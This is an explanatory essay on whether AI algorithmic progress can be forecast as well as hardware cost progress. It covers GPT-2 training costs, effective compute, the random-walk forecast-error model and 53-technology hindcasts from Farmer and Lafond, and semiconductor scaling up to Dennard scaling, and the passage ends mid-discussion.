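# Is Algorithmic Progress in AI as Forecastable as Hardware Progress?

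## Hardware progress, algorithmic progress and what it means to forecast them

Training an AI system such as a language model means adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen for two reasons. Chips now do more arithmetic per dollar, which is hardware progress, and researchers have found methods and data that get the same result with less arithmetic, which is algorithmic progress. Estimating what AI will cost in five years, or who will be able to afford it, requires extrapolating both. Hardware costs have a long statistical record, including tests of past forecasts for 53 technologies. The record for AI algorithms covers little more than a decade, and its unit of measurement is harder to define.

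### The falling cost of GPT-2

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The run took a week and cost about $43,000, at about $8 per chip per hour. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with three hours of training that cost about $73. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy put the fall in cost at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

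To separate the effect of better chips from that of better methods, we need to count the arithmetic used in training, not just the price. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule estimates that for each token (a word or piece of a word) a model reads, training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and probably read about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, so its training took about 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion, or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

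Karpathy had already replicated GPT-2 in 2024 for $672, and Gundlach analyzed where the savings came from in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). The replication matched GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of better-chosen text, so it needed roughly a third of the original's FLOP. Chips had meanwhile become about ten times cheaper per operation. In 2019, a device with a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second rented for $8 an hour. In 2024, an Nvidia H100, with a peak of 1,979 trillion, rented for $3.44 an hour.

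Dividing an original cost of $50,000 by 10 and then by 3 gives about $1,670, which is still more than Karpathy paid. The remaining gap is a factor of 2.5, or 2.1 if the original cost was $43,000, and Gundlach puts it at roughly 2.25. It may reflect software that keeps the chips working closer to their peak speed, a gain that neither price lists nor operation counts measure. It may also be an artefact, because OpenAI did not report how many passes through the training text it used for GPT-2, and later papers give figures from 12 to 100. Gundlach assumed 10 and warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. The algorithmic factor therefore depends on a guess, while the hardware factor comes from published prices and specifications.

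Algorithmic progress is easier to measure when the hardware is fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Because the chips stayed the same, all of the speedup came from software, and Gundlach estimates that nearly all of it came from needing fewer operations.

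### Price-performance, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The usual measure of hardware progress is price-performance, the computing speed or capacity that a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates it for AI chips by adding up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose about 49 percent a year, which means the cost of an operation fell about 33 percent a year (1/1.49 ≈ 0.67).

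Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. The name is a little misleading, because better training data counts too. The size of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, obtain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* by the old method and record its performance.
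2. Train a model with the same compute *C*, add the improvement, and record the new, higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that the old method would have needed to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. One can also start from the performance that the old method reaches with compute *C*, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does, and find how little compute the new method needs to match it. With a gain of 5, it needs *C*/5. Either way, the gain is relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm, and a different reference can give a different gain.

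Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain since some base year. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP and methods with a gain of 20 over those of the base year, the effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is how much compute an equally good model would have needed with the old methods. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared this to adjusting money for inflation, because the same number of FLOP could train a better model in 2019 than in 2012.

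Since actual compute is itself money multiplied by price-performance, the whole relation is

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × compute-equivalent gain

and the gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown found that between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold. Over the same seven years, hardware that doubled its price-performance every two years would have become 11 times cheaper per operation. Together that makes 44 × 11, or 484 times as much for the same dollar. Spending is a separate factor. A company that multiplies its training budget by ten gets ten times the effective compute with no progress of either kind.

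The multiplication is exact only if the compute-equivalent gain is the same for small and large training runs, which isn't true of some improvements. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. For improvements like this, cheaper chips lead to larger runs, which increase the algorithmic gain, so a forecaster cannot treat hardware and algorithmic progress as independent.

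Controlled comparisons like these are also rare. For most AI systems, researchers infer algorithmic progress from the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional model as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is now an index of capabilities, *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If the index rises 12-fold while compute rises fourfold, then *A* has tripled. Economists estimate national productivity in the same way, as the output that labour and capital do not account for. Both estimates absorb measurement errors, so any mistake in the index or the compute figures ends up in *A*.

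### Yearly rates as logarithms

Papers report rates of progress as percentages, multiples per year, and doubling or halving times. Natural logarithms put them on one scale. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the logarithmic rate is ln *g*, and the required compute halves every (ln 2)/(ln *g*) years. For a threefold yearly gain, ln 3 is 1.10, so the required compute halves every 0.693/1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

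| Rate of improvement | Factor per year | Log units per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 0.35 | 24 months |
| Price-performance of AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 0.40 | 21 months |
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) | 1.68 | 0.52 | 16 months |
| Threefold a year | 3.00 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Tenfold a year | 10.00 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

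Logarithms are convenient because they turn gains that multiply into rates that add. If chips improve by 0.40 log units a year and algorithms by 1.10, the combined rate is 1.50. This is a factor of about 4.5 a year, which halves the cost of a given result every five and a half months. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two has an error of 0.69 log units, whether it was too high or too low.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

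For any state of manufacturing, there is a number of components, such as transistors, per chip at which each component costs least. With fewer, the manufacturer wastes packaging, and with more, too many chips come out faulty. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he reported that the industry had kept pace, but he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page.

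Researchers on technology now use the name for something broader. In its general form Moore's law is the model in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage per year, whatever the technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ *e*^(*μt*)

where *p*₀ is the cost at the start, *p*ₜ the cost after *t* years and *μ* the logarithmic rate, which is negative when cost is falling. Solar modules have followed such a path since 1980 at about 10 percent a year: a module that costs $100 now would cost $90 next year and $81 the year after.

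Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Solar panel prices, for example, have dropped by about 20 percent each time the world's installed capacity doubled (Our World in Data, *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled*). At that rate, a panel that costs $100 after the first million units would cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million. Wright's law and the general Moore's law give different forecasts when the pace of production changes. If every factory closed, the general Moore's law would still imply cheaper panels next year, but Wright's law would not.

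### Three tests of forecastability

A curve that fits the past is easy to find. For a forecast to be worth planning around, three further things have to hold.

The quantity has to be measurable in a consistent way, so that figures from 2012 and 2026 refer to the same thing. Farmer and Lafond call finding such invariant units a ubiquitous problem. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does not change, but a modern television does far more than the one it replaced. Chips fall between these two cases. Their speed depends on how many digits each number carries, and newer chips gain much of their speed from using short, imprecise numbers. Our World in Data compares all chips at 32-bit precision, while Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give different trends.

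AI performance is even harder to measure. A gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics exam isn't equivalent to the same gain on a general-knowledge quiz, so Davidson and colleagues convert improvements into compute. But Gundlach and colleagues show that, measured this way, progress across a series of models can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

Past forecasts of the quantity must also have had errors of known size. Measuring those errors takes many forecasts, made without knowledge of the outcome and then scored. Moore's projection for 1975 came true, but a single success is little evidence of how far off the next forecast might be. Expert opinion has a patchy record where anyone has checked it. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. When real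 forecasts are scarce, statisticians use hindcasts, in which they forecast using only the data available at a past date and compare the result with what followed.

Finally, those errors must be small relative to the predicted change. Suppose forecasts of some cost are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, or 0.41 log units. That is tolerable if the predicted change is a tenfold fall, or 2.30 log units. If the predicted fall is 20 percent, or 0.22 log units, the typical error is nearly twice as large as the change, and even the direction is in doubt. Coal shows why small errors alone are not enough. Its inflation-adjusted price has moved within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend, so a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would have made modest errors without predicting any progress, because there was none.

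### Fast progress and predictable progress

None of these tests depends on how fast a technology improves. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of milk in the United States fell by about 0.02 log units a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84, about forty times as fast. The standard deviation of the yearly changes was 0.02 for milk and 0.83 for sequencing, so the two were about equally uncertain relative to the change expected in a single year. Transistors improved more slowly than sequencing, at 0.50 log units a year, but the standard deviation was only 0.24, which made their next year's change much easier to predict.

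Across all the improving technologies, those that improved faster also tended to improve more erratically. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest either that investors in technology accept more risk for higher returns or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

AI software seems to be improving extremely fast, but at a very uncertain rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over three years, those bounds compound to gains of 8-fold and 125,000-fold. For the price-performance of AI chips, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, which compounds to a gain of between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold over three years. The comparison is rough because the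 chip interval comes from resampling data and Ho's comes from personal judgement. Both intervals also describe uncertainty about the rate in a past or present period, and a forecaster must also consider whether the rate will change.

In the chip data, price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Extrapolating from the first six quarters to the next six would have missed most of the improvement.

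## How hardware costs are forecast and how large the errors have been

A forecaster who extends a trend needs to know how large the error is likely to be, and the history of one technology is a poor guide. AI chips improved much faster after mid-2024 than before, which may have been a rare break or the kind of change most technologies go through every few years. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in how fast they improve and how much they fluctuate. They call this assumption bold. If it holds, errors in forecasting the cost of titanium or solar panels help show what errors to expect for computer memory, and a single test can combine thousands of forecast errors.

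### A random walk with drift

The older method is to fit a straight line. A constant percentage fall is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the forecaster finds the line that passes closest to the past points and extends it:

log cost in year *t* = *y*₀ + *μt* + *e*ₜ

Here *μ* is the logarithmic rate from the general Moore's law, and *e*ₜ is the deviation from the line in year *t*. Each year's deviation is independent of the one before, so next year's forecast is on the line however high the cost is this year.

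Farmer and Lafond start from last year's cost instead:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change in *y*) and *n*ₜ is a random shock. The shocks have an average of zero and a standard deviation *K*, the volatility. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After *t* years the log cost is *y*₀ + *μt* plus the sum of all the shocks so far. The regression line has only the current year's shock in that place, so under the random walk shocks accumulate and under the regression they do not.

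Suppose a product's cost has been falling by 10 percent a year and should be 90 this year, but a shortage of materials pushes it up to 120. The regression line would give a forecast of about 81 for next year, or a little more after refitting. The random walk would give 108, which is 10 percent below the current cost.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used regression lines to make hindcasts for 62 technologies. Its solar power data ran from 1977 to 2009, and costs had risen in the final years, partly because materials had become more expensive. The forecast for the following year therefore dropped sharply from the last observed cost to the trend line. Nagy and colleagues knew they could have started from the last observed cost, but they kept to the trend line because earlier researchers had presented these laws that way and because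 the errors were more stable. Using a similar dataset, Farmer and Lafond later found that the random walk, which starts from the last observed cost, gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

There is other evidence for working with yearly changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested experience curves, which forecast only slightly better than a simple time trend. It fitted lines relating costs to cumulative production, and in about half the cases a standard diagnostic indicated that the good fit might be spurious, arising only because both quantities had trends. The paper did not test this rigorously, because most of its data series were too short.

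The forecast itself needs very little arithmetic. The forecaster takes the average of the last *m* yearly changes as the estimate of the drift, written *μ̂*, and adds it once for each year ahead. For a horizon of *τ* years:

forecast of log cost = *y*ₜ + *μ̂τ*

The estimated drift is the average yearly change in log cost. The intermediate costs cancel out of this average, so the drift depends only on the first and last costs. If a cost fell from $100 to $61 over five years, the drift is ln(0.61)/5, or about −0.099 per year, and the forecast for five years later is $61 × 0.61, or about $37.

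### How the errors grow with the horizon

The error is the actual log cost minus the forecast. The actual log cost after *τ* years will be *y*ₜ + *μτ* plus the shocks that arrive in those years, so

error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + (*n*ₜ₊₁ + … + *n*ₜ₊τ)

The second part is the sum of *τ* independent shocks, each with variance *K*² (the square of its standard deviation). The variances of independent quantities add, so this part has variance *τK*².

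The first part comes from not knowing the true drift. The estimate *μ̂* is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster then multiplies any mistake in the drift by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*². Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two parts add:

expected squared error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from random changes in future years, which no amount of past data can reduce. If it were the only term, a forecast four times as far ahead would have twice the typical error. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, which causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer.

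The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. For a forecast five years ahead from 37 yearly changes, they are 5 and 0.68, so 88% of the expected squared error comes from future shocks. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes, they are 20 and 80, so 80% of the error comes from not knowing the drift.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. Estimating it multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 when *m* is 5 and 1.06 when *m* is 37. It also makes the errors follow Student's *t* distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

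The formula makes errors comparable across technologies. An error of 0.1 log units in a one-year forecast would be very large for milk and small for transistors, which are about ten times as volatile. Dividing each error by the technology's volatility and by the square root of *τ* + *τ*²/*m* should give the same distribution for any technology at any horizon, a prediction the researchers could test.

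### Shocks that carry over

In the cost data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one, and so does a year of slow progress. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this autocorrelation by letting part of each shock recur a year later:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *μ* + *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁

If *θ* is 0.63, a shock that raises costs by 0.10 log units this year adds another 0.063 next year. Part of this correlation may come from how people record costs. Yearly figures are often averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes correlated even if the underlying shocks are independent.

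Carried-over shocks make long-range errors larger than the yearly changes suggest. A shock with standard deviation *σ* eventually moves the cost by (1 + *θ*)*σ*, but the variance of the yearly changes is only (1 + *θ*²)*σ*². For long horizons and long records, Lafond and colleagues therefore give a short version of the formula:

expected squared error ≈ *K*² × (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

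With *θ* = 0.63 the middle factor is 2.66/1.40, or 1.9, so the typical error is about 38 percent larger than it would be without autocorrelation. The fuller formula, which also works at shorter horizons, is

expected squared error = *K*² *A*\*/(1 + *θ*²), where *A*\* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond also tried using the autocorrelation to adjust the forecast itself, but this reduced the squared errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. They therefore kept the simple forecast and used *θ* only to widen the error bars.

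### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

The test data came mostly from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost histories at the Santa Fe Institute. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond were left with 66 technologies. More than half were chemicals, many with data from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The rest included energy technologies, household appliances, food, DNA sequencing and computer hardware.

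They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount at a lenient 10 percent threshold. The 13 they removed included crude oil, gasoline, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by 0.13 log units a year.

For each hindcast, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five most recent yearly changes. They forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, recorded the errors, then moved forward a year and started again. Five changes provide very little data for these estimates, but they chose a short window because it left more years to score and because they wanted to test the error formula more than to make the best possible forecasts.

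This procedure gives 8,212 possible forecasts. The main test used the 6,391 that extend no more than 20 years ahead. Long series count for much more than short ones, because a series of *T* years gives (*T* − 6)(*T* − 5)/2 forecasts. The 38 years of transistor data provide 528 forecasts, and the eight years of data on sorbitol, a sweetener, provide three. Milk, with 79 years of data, provides 2,701 forecasts, a third of the total. It also provides a fifth of the forecasts within 20 years, while transistors, memory chips and hard disks together provide about 15 percent. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

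The forecasts also overlap. One made in 1980 for 1990 and another made in 1981 for 1991 share nine years of shocks, so they are not independent tests. To allow for this, the researchers simulated thousands of datasets with the same number of technologies and years, ran the same hindcasts on them and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

Without autocorrelation, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With *θ* = 0.63, the predictions matched the real errors well at horizons from 3 to 20 years. At one and two years, the real errors were somewhat larger than predicted but still within the simulated range. The distribution of errors also matched Student's *t* distribution well. Depending on the measure used, 16 to 21 percent of simulated datasets deviated from it as much as the real errors did.

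This would be more impressive if they had known *θ* in advance, but they chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated *θ* for each technology and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and with that value the simulated datasets almost never showed such a large gap. Still, they could not have fitted every possible pattern by adjusting one number. The same value had to work for 20 horizons at once, and possibly no value would have.

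They also varied the length of the window. The errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by roughly as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. If a technology's drift changed over time, old data would mislead the forecaster and a longer window might not help. The comparison stops at 16 because fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data for a longer window.

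At long horizons, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be due to chance. Longer forecasts showed evidence of a real bias, although far fewer technologies have records long enough to test them.

### A forecast for transistors

We can forecast the transistor's cost five years after the end of the data using its drift of −0.50, its volatility of 0.24, the 37 yearly changes from which these are estimated, and *θ* = 0.63.

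1. The predicted change is 5 × −0.50 = −2.50 log units. Since *e*^2.5 is 12.2, the median forecast is that a dollar will buy about 12 times as many transistors.
2. The horizon and sample terms are *τ* + *τ*²/*m* = 5 + 25/37 = 5.68.
3. With autocorrelation, *A*\* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 5.68 = 13.6.
4. Dividing by 1 + *θ*² = 1.40 gives about 9.8, and multiplying by *K*² = 0.0576 gives an expected squared error of 0.56.
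5. The square root is 0.75 log units, and *e*^0.75 is 2.1. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about 2.1 in either direction.

If a set of transistors costs $100 at the end of the data, the median forecast of its cost five years later is $8.20. The cost has about a two-in-three chance of being between $3.90 and $17.40, and the 95 percent range is about $1.80 to $37. Even $37 is well below $100, so the forecaster can be confident of a large fall but not of its size.

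Even an infinitely long record would lower the factor of 2.1 only to 2.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from shocks that have not happened yet. A record of only five yearly changes, with the same volatility, would raise it to 2.6.

The same calculation for other technologies gives quite different results:

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Yearly changes | Median gain in 5 years | One standard deviation | Predicted change ÷ standard deviation |
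|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 18-fold | factor of 2.9 | 2.8 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 9.5-fold | factor of 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.6 | 1.1 |

The last column compares the predicted change with the likely error, both in log units, and is the most useful for judging whether a forecast is worth having. Solar modules have the smallest error in the table, a factor of 1.6, but they also improve slowly, so there is about a one in seven chance that they would cost more after five years than at the start. The error for memory chips is a factor of 3.3, more than twice as large in log units, but their cost is much more certain to fall because the predicted fall is larger.

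If the drift stays constant, forecast errors become smaller relative to the predicted change as the horizon lengthens. Over 20 years, the median gain for transistors is about 22,000-fold, and one standard deviation is a factor of about six. An error of that size would ruin a budget, but it is small compared with the predicted gain. The long-range bias in the hindcasts is a reason for caution, since progress over such periods has tended to fall short of the forecasts.

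### Speed and volatility

Farmer and Lafond also put numbers on the tendency of faster technologies to improve more erratically. Their straight-line fit is

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

and it accounts for 87 percent of the variation in volatility between technologies. For memory chips it gives 0.36, close to the actual 0.38. For transistors it gives 0.40, far above the actual 0.24, so transistors were unusually steady for something that improved so fast. DNA sequencing was more erratic than the line implies, at 0.83 compared with 0.66.

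Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 0.2 log units a year: transistors, memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The fit for fast technologies therefore depends on very few cases. A second fit, on logarithmic scales, gives the slow technologies more influence. It finds that volatility is proportional to the rate of improvement raised to the power 0.72, so a technology that improves ten times as fast is about five times as volatile. On average, then, faster technologies have larger forecast errors, but the errors are somewhat smaller relative to how much the technologies change.

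### What happened after the forecasts

People who design hindcasts already know the outcome, so forecasts published beforehand are a better test. A few exist for energy technologies.

Farmer and Lafond forecast solar module prices from a starting point of $0.82 per watt in 2013, and gave about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than that. Their formula implies a median of about $0.30 for 2023, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.15 to $0.62. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports an actual 2023 price of about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which would be slightly lower in 2013 dollars. This is close to the median, but it is the result of only one forecast.

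Baumgärtner and Farmer still use the same method for error bars, and they report that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within its 95 percent intervals. The intervals are wide, which weakens this evidence. The ten-year interval for solar modules ran from about $0.07 to $1.29 per watt, so the price could have risen by half and stayed within it.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from four statistical methods with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The statistical forecasts used data available at various past dates, and the horizons were ten years at most. Way explained the results in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The statistical methods'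 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the actual cost, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

All the methods, including the statistical ones, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, whereas the long-range hindcasts overestimated it. Six technologies compared in a single year are too few to establish a general bias, especially since the same good luck can affect several energy technologies at once. The underestimates are still evidence against the idea that trend extrapolation is always too optimistic.

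### Selection, units and misspecification

Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies that had improved significantly over their whole record and removed the other 13. A forecaster in 1970 could not have made that selection. It probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, since a technology that improved for ten years and then got more expensive is likely to fail the significance test and be removed. Farmer and Lafond reply that they were interested in technologies that improve, and that the results are not sensitive to which technologies they include. When they removed about half of the 53 at random, 10,000 times, the errors still grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. This is good evidence that no small group of the 53 drives the result, but it doesn't show how the errors would change if removed technologies such as nuclear power and gasoline were included.

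The database that the 53 technologies came from was already selective. Lafond and colleagues, who used 51 of them, point out that it consists of experience curves other researchers had published and is not a representative sample. People are more likely to collect and publish data on a product that got steadily cheaper than on one that didn't. Lafond and colleagues know of no better database, and they accept that this selection limits how far the results apply to other technologies.

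The units are also crude. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip performs very differently from those of the past, and for milk and cars the database has a measure of performance instead of a cost. They argue that crude units only make forecasting harder, so it is surprising that the forecasts work as well as they do. Farmer and Lafond similarly regard their results as a lower bound and expect that better data would very likely make the forecasts more accurate. This argument is convincing if changes in quality act as random noise, but if quality improves steadily, the cost per unit can be easy to forecast and still be the wrong quantity to measure. The price of a transistor is not enough to determine the price of computation, because the speed of a chip also depends on how its designers use the transistors.

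Farmer and Lafond concede much of the last objection, that the model may be wrong. They set out to determine whether it is well specified, among other questions, and say that they could not. They would be surprised if *θ* were the same for every technology, but the series are too short to estimate it separately for each one. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the single value may compensate for something the model leaves out. They also argue that hindcasting is most valuable when the model is wrong, because it measures the errors that people would actually have made. Some of the technologies in the data had sudden changes of trend, and the results already include the errors from those changes.

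A more complicated model would not necessarily forecast better. Nagy and colleagues tried one that combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of their final comparison. Baumgärtner and Farmer explain that when data are scarce, mistakes in estimating a model's parameters usually cause far more error than the model's simplicity does.

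Simple forecasting models work less well when a technology has parts that improve at different rates. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year since 1980, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs become a larger share of the total, and the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A random walk with constant drift, fitted to the total cost, would extend the past decline below that level.

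## Why hardware trends held, and where they broke

Hindcasts measure how far costs have strayed from past trends, but a forecaster also needs some idea of what sustains a trend and what could stop it. Chips improved steadily for decades partly because engineers could repeat the same physical step many times. The industry also planned each step years ahead and hired more and more people to carry it out. In the mid-2000s one part of this process stopped working, and clock speeds stalled within a few years while transistor counts kept rising.

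### Repeated shrinking and many smaller improvements

Manufacturers print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers, and finer lines let them fit more transistors on each chip. The industry's 15-year plan, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), defines a new generation of manufacturing, or node, as the point when line spacing shrinks to about 0.7 times its previous value. A transistor then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit. The standard measure of spacing fell from 350 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in 1995 to 250 in 1997, 180 in 1999 and 130 in 2001.

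The cost per transistor or bit of memory had been falling by 25 to 30 percent a year. To keep that up, according to the ITRS, manufacturers had to do more besides printing finer lines. They also had to run their equipment more productively, raise the share of chips that worked, use larger wafers and lay out circuits more compactly.

When progress has many sources, their good and bad years tend to cancel out. If 16 equally important improvements fluctuate independently, their total fluctuates a quarter as much, relative to its average, as each one does. Manufacturers could also offset slow progress in one area by speeding up another. ITRS projected that they would need 450-millimetre wafers in 2013, or sooner if printing or chip design fell behind schedule.

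### A schedule for the whole industry

A new node requires new printing machines, packaging, test equipment and design software. These come from different companies and are of little use until all of them are ready. In the lecture *The Technology Roadmap*, Kahng (2010) called the roadmap an "enabling mechanism" for Moore's law because it synchronised these suppliers. More than 1,000 people worked on each new edition.

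A published schedule can also affect the progress it forecasts. ITRS observed that companies often treated its figures as targets to beat, which soon made many of the figures obsolete. The 1994 roadmap had projected a new node every three years, but new nodes arrived every two. On a three-year cycle, the 350-nanometre spacing of 1995 would have shrunk to 175 by 2001. The actual spacing was about 124, which allows twice as many transistors in the same area. The official forecast was therefore too cautious by a factor of two within six years, even for the most regular quantity in the industry.

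### More researchers for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Under their model, in which growth equals the number of researchers times their productivity, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years for a doubling. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which amounts to an 18-fold decline in a little over 40 years.

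Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions why anyone would expect the effort per doubling to stay constant. After about 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Measured by density added, each researcher has become nearly two million times as productive. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but a forecast that density will keep doubling on schedule still assumes that research budgets will keep growing.

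Chip factories also became more expensive. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2004 estimate that the cost of a factory was doubling every three years. The industry could afford this as long as its sales grew, so the trend in chip density depended on demand as well as physics.

### Dennard scaling

For about 30 years, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them used no more power than before. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

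*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the electric charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip takes per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Capacitance falls to 0.7 and *V*² to 0.49. The smaller transistor switches faster, so *f* can rise to 1.4. The product is 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.5. Each transistor uses half the power and twice as many fit, so the chip uses the same power as before and runs 40 percent faster.

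Bohr's *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (2007) describes these rules as a roadmap that gave the industry systematic and predictable improvements. In practice, scaling was never quite that regular. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), voltages stayed at 5 volts during the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power per unit of area kept rising even after voltages began to fall.

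Eventually the voltage could not go much lower. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold voltage at which it switches on. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), voltages were difficult to reduce below 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

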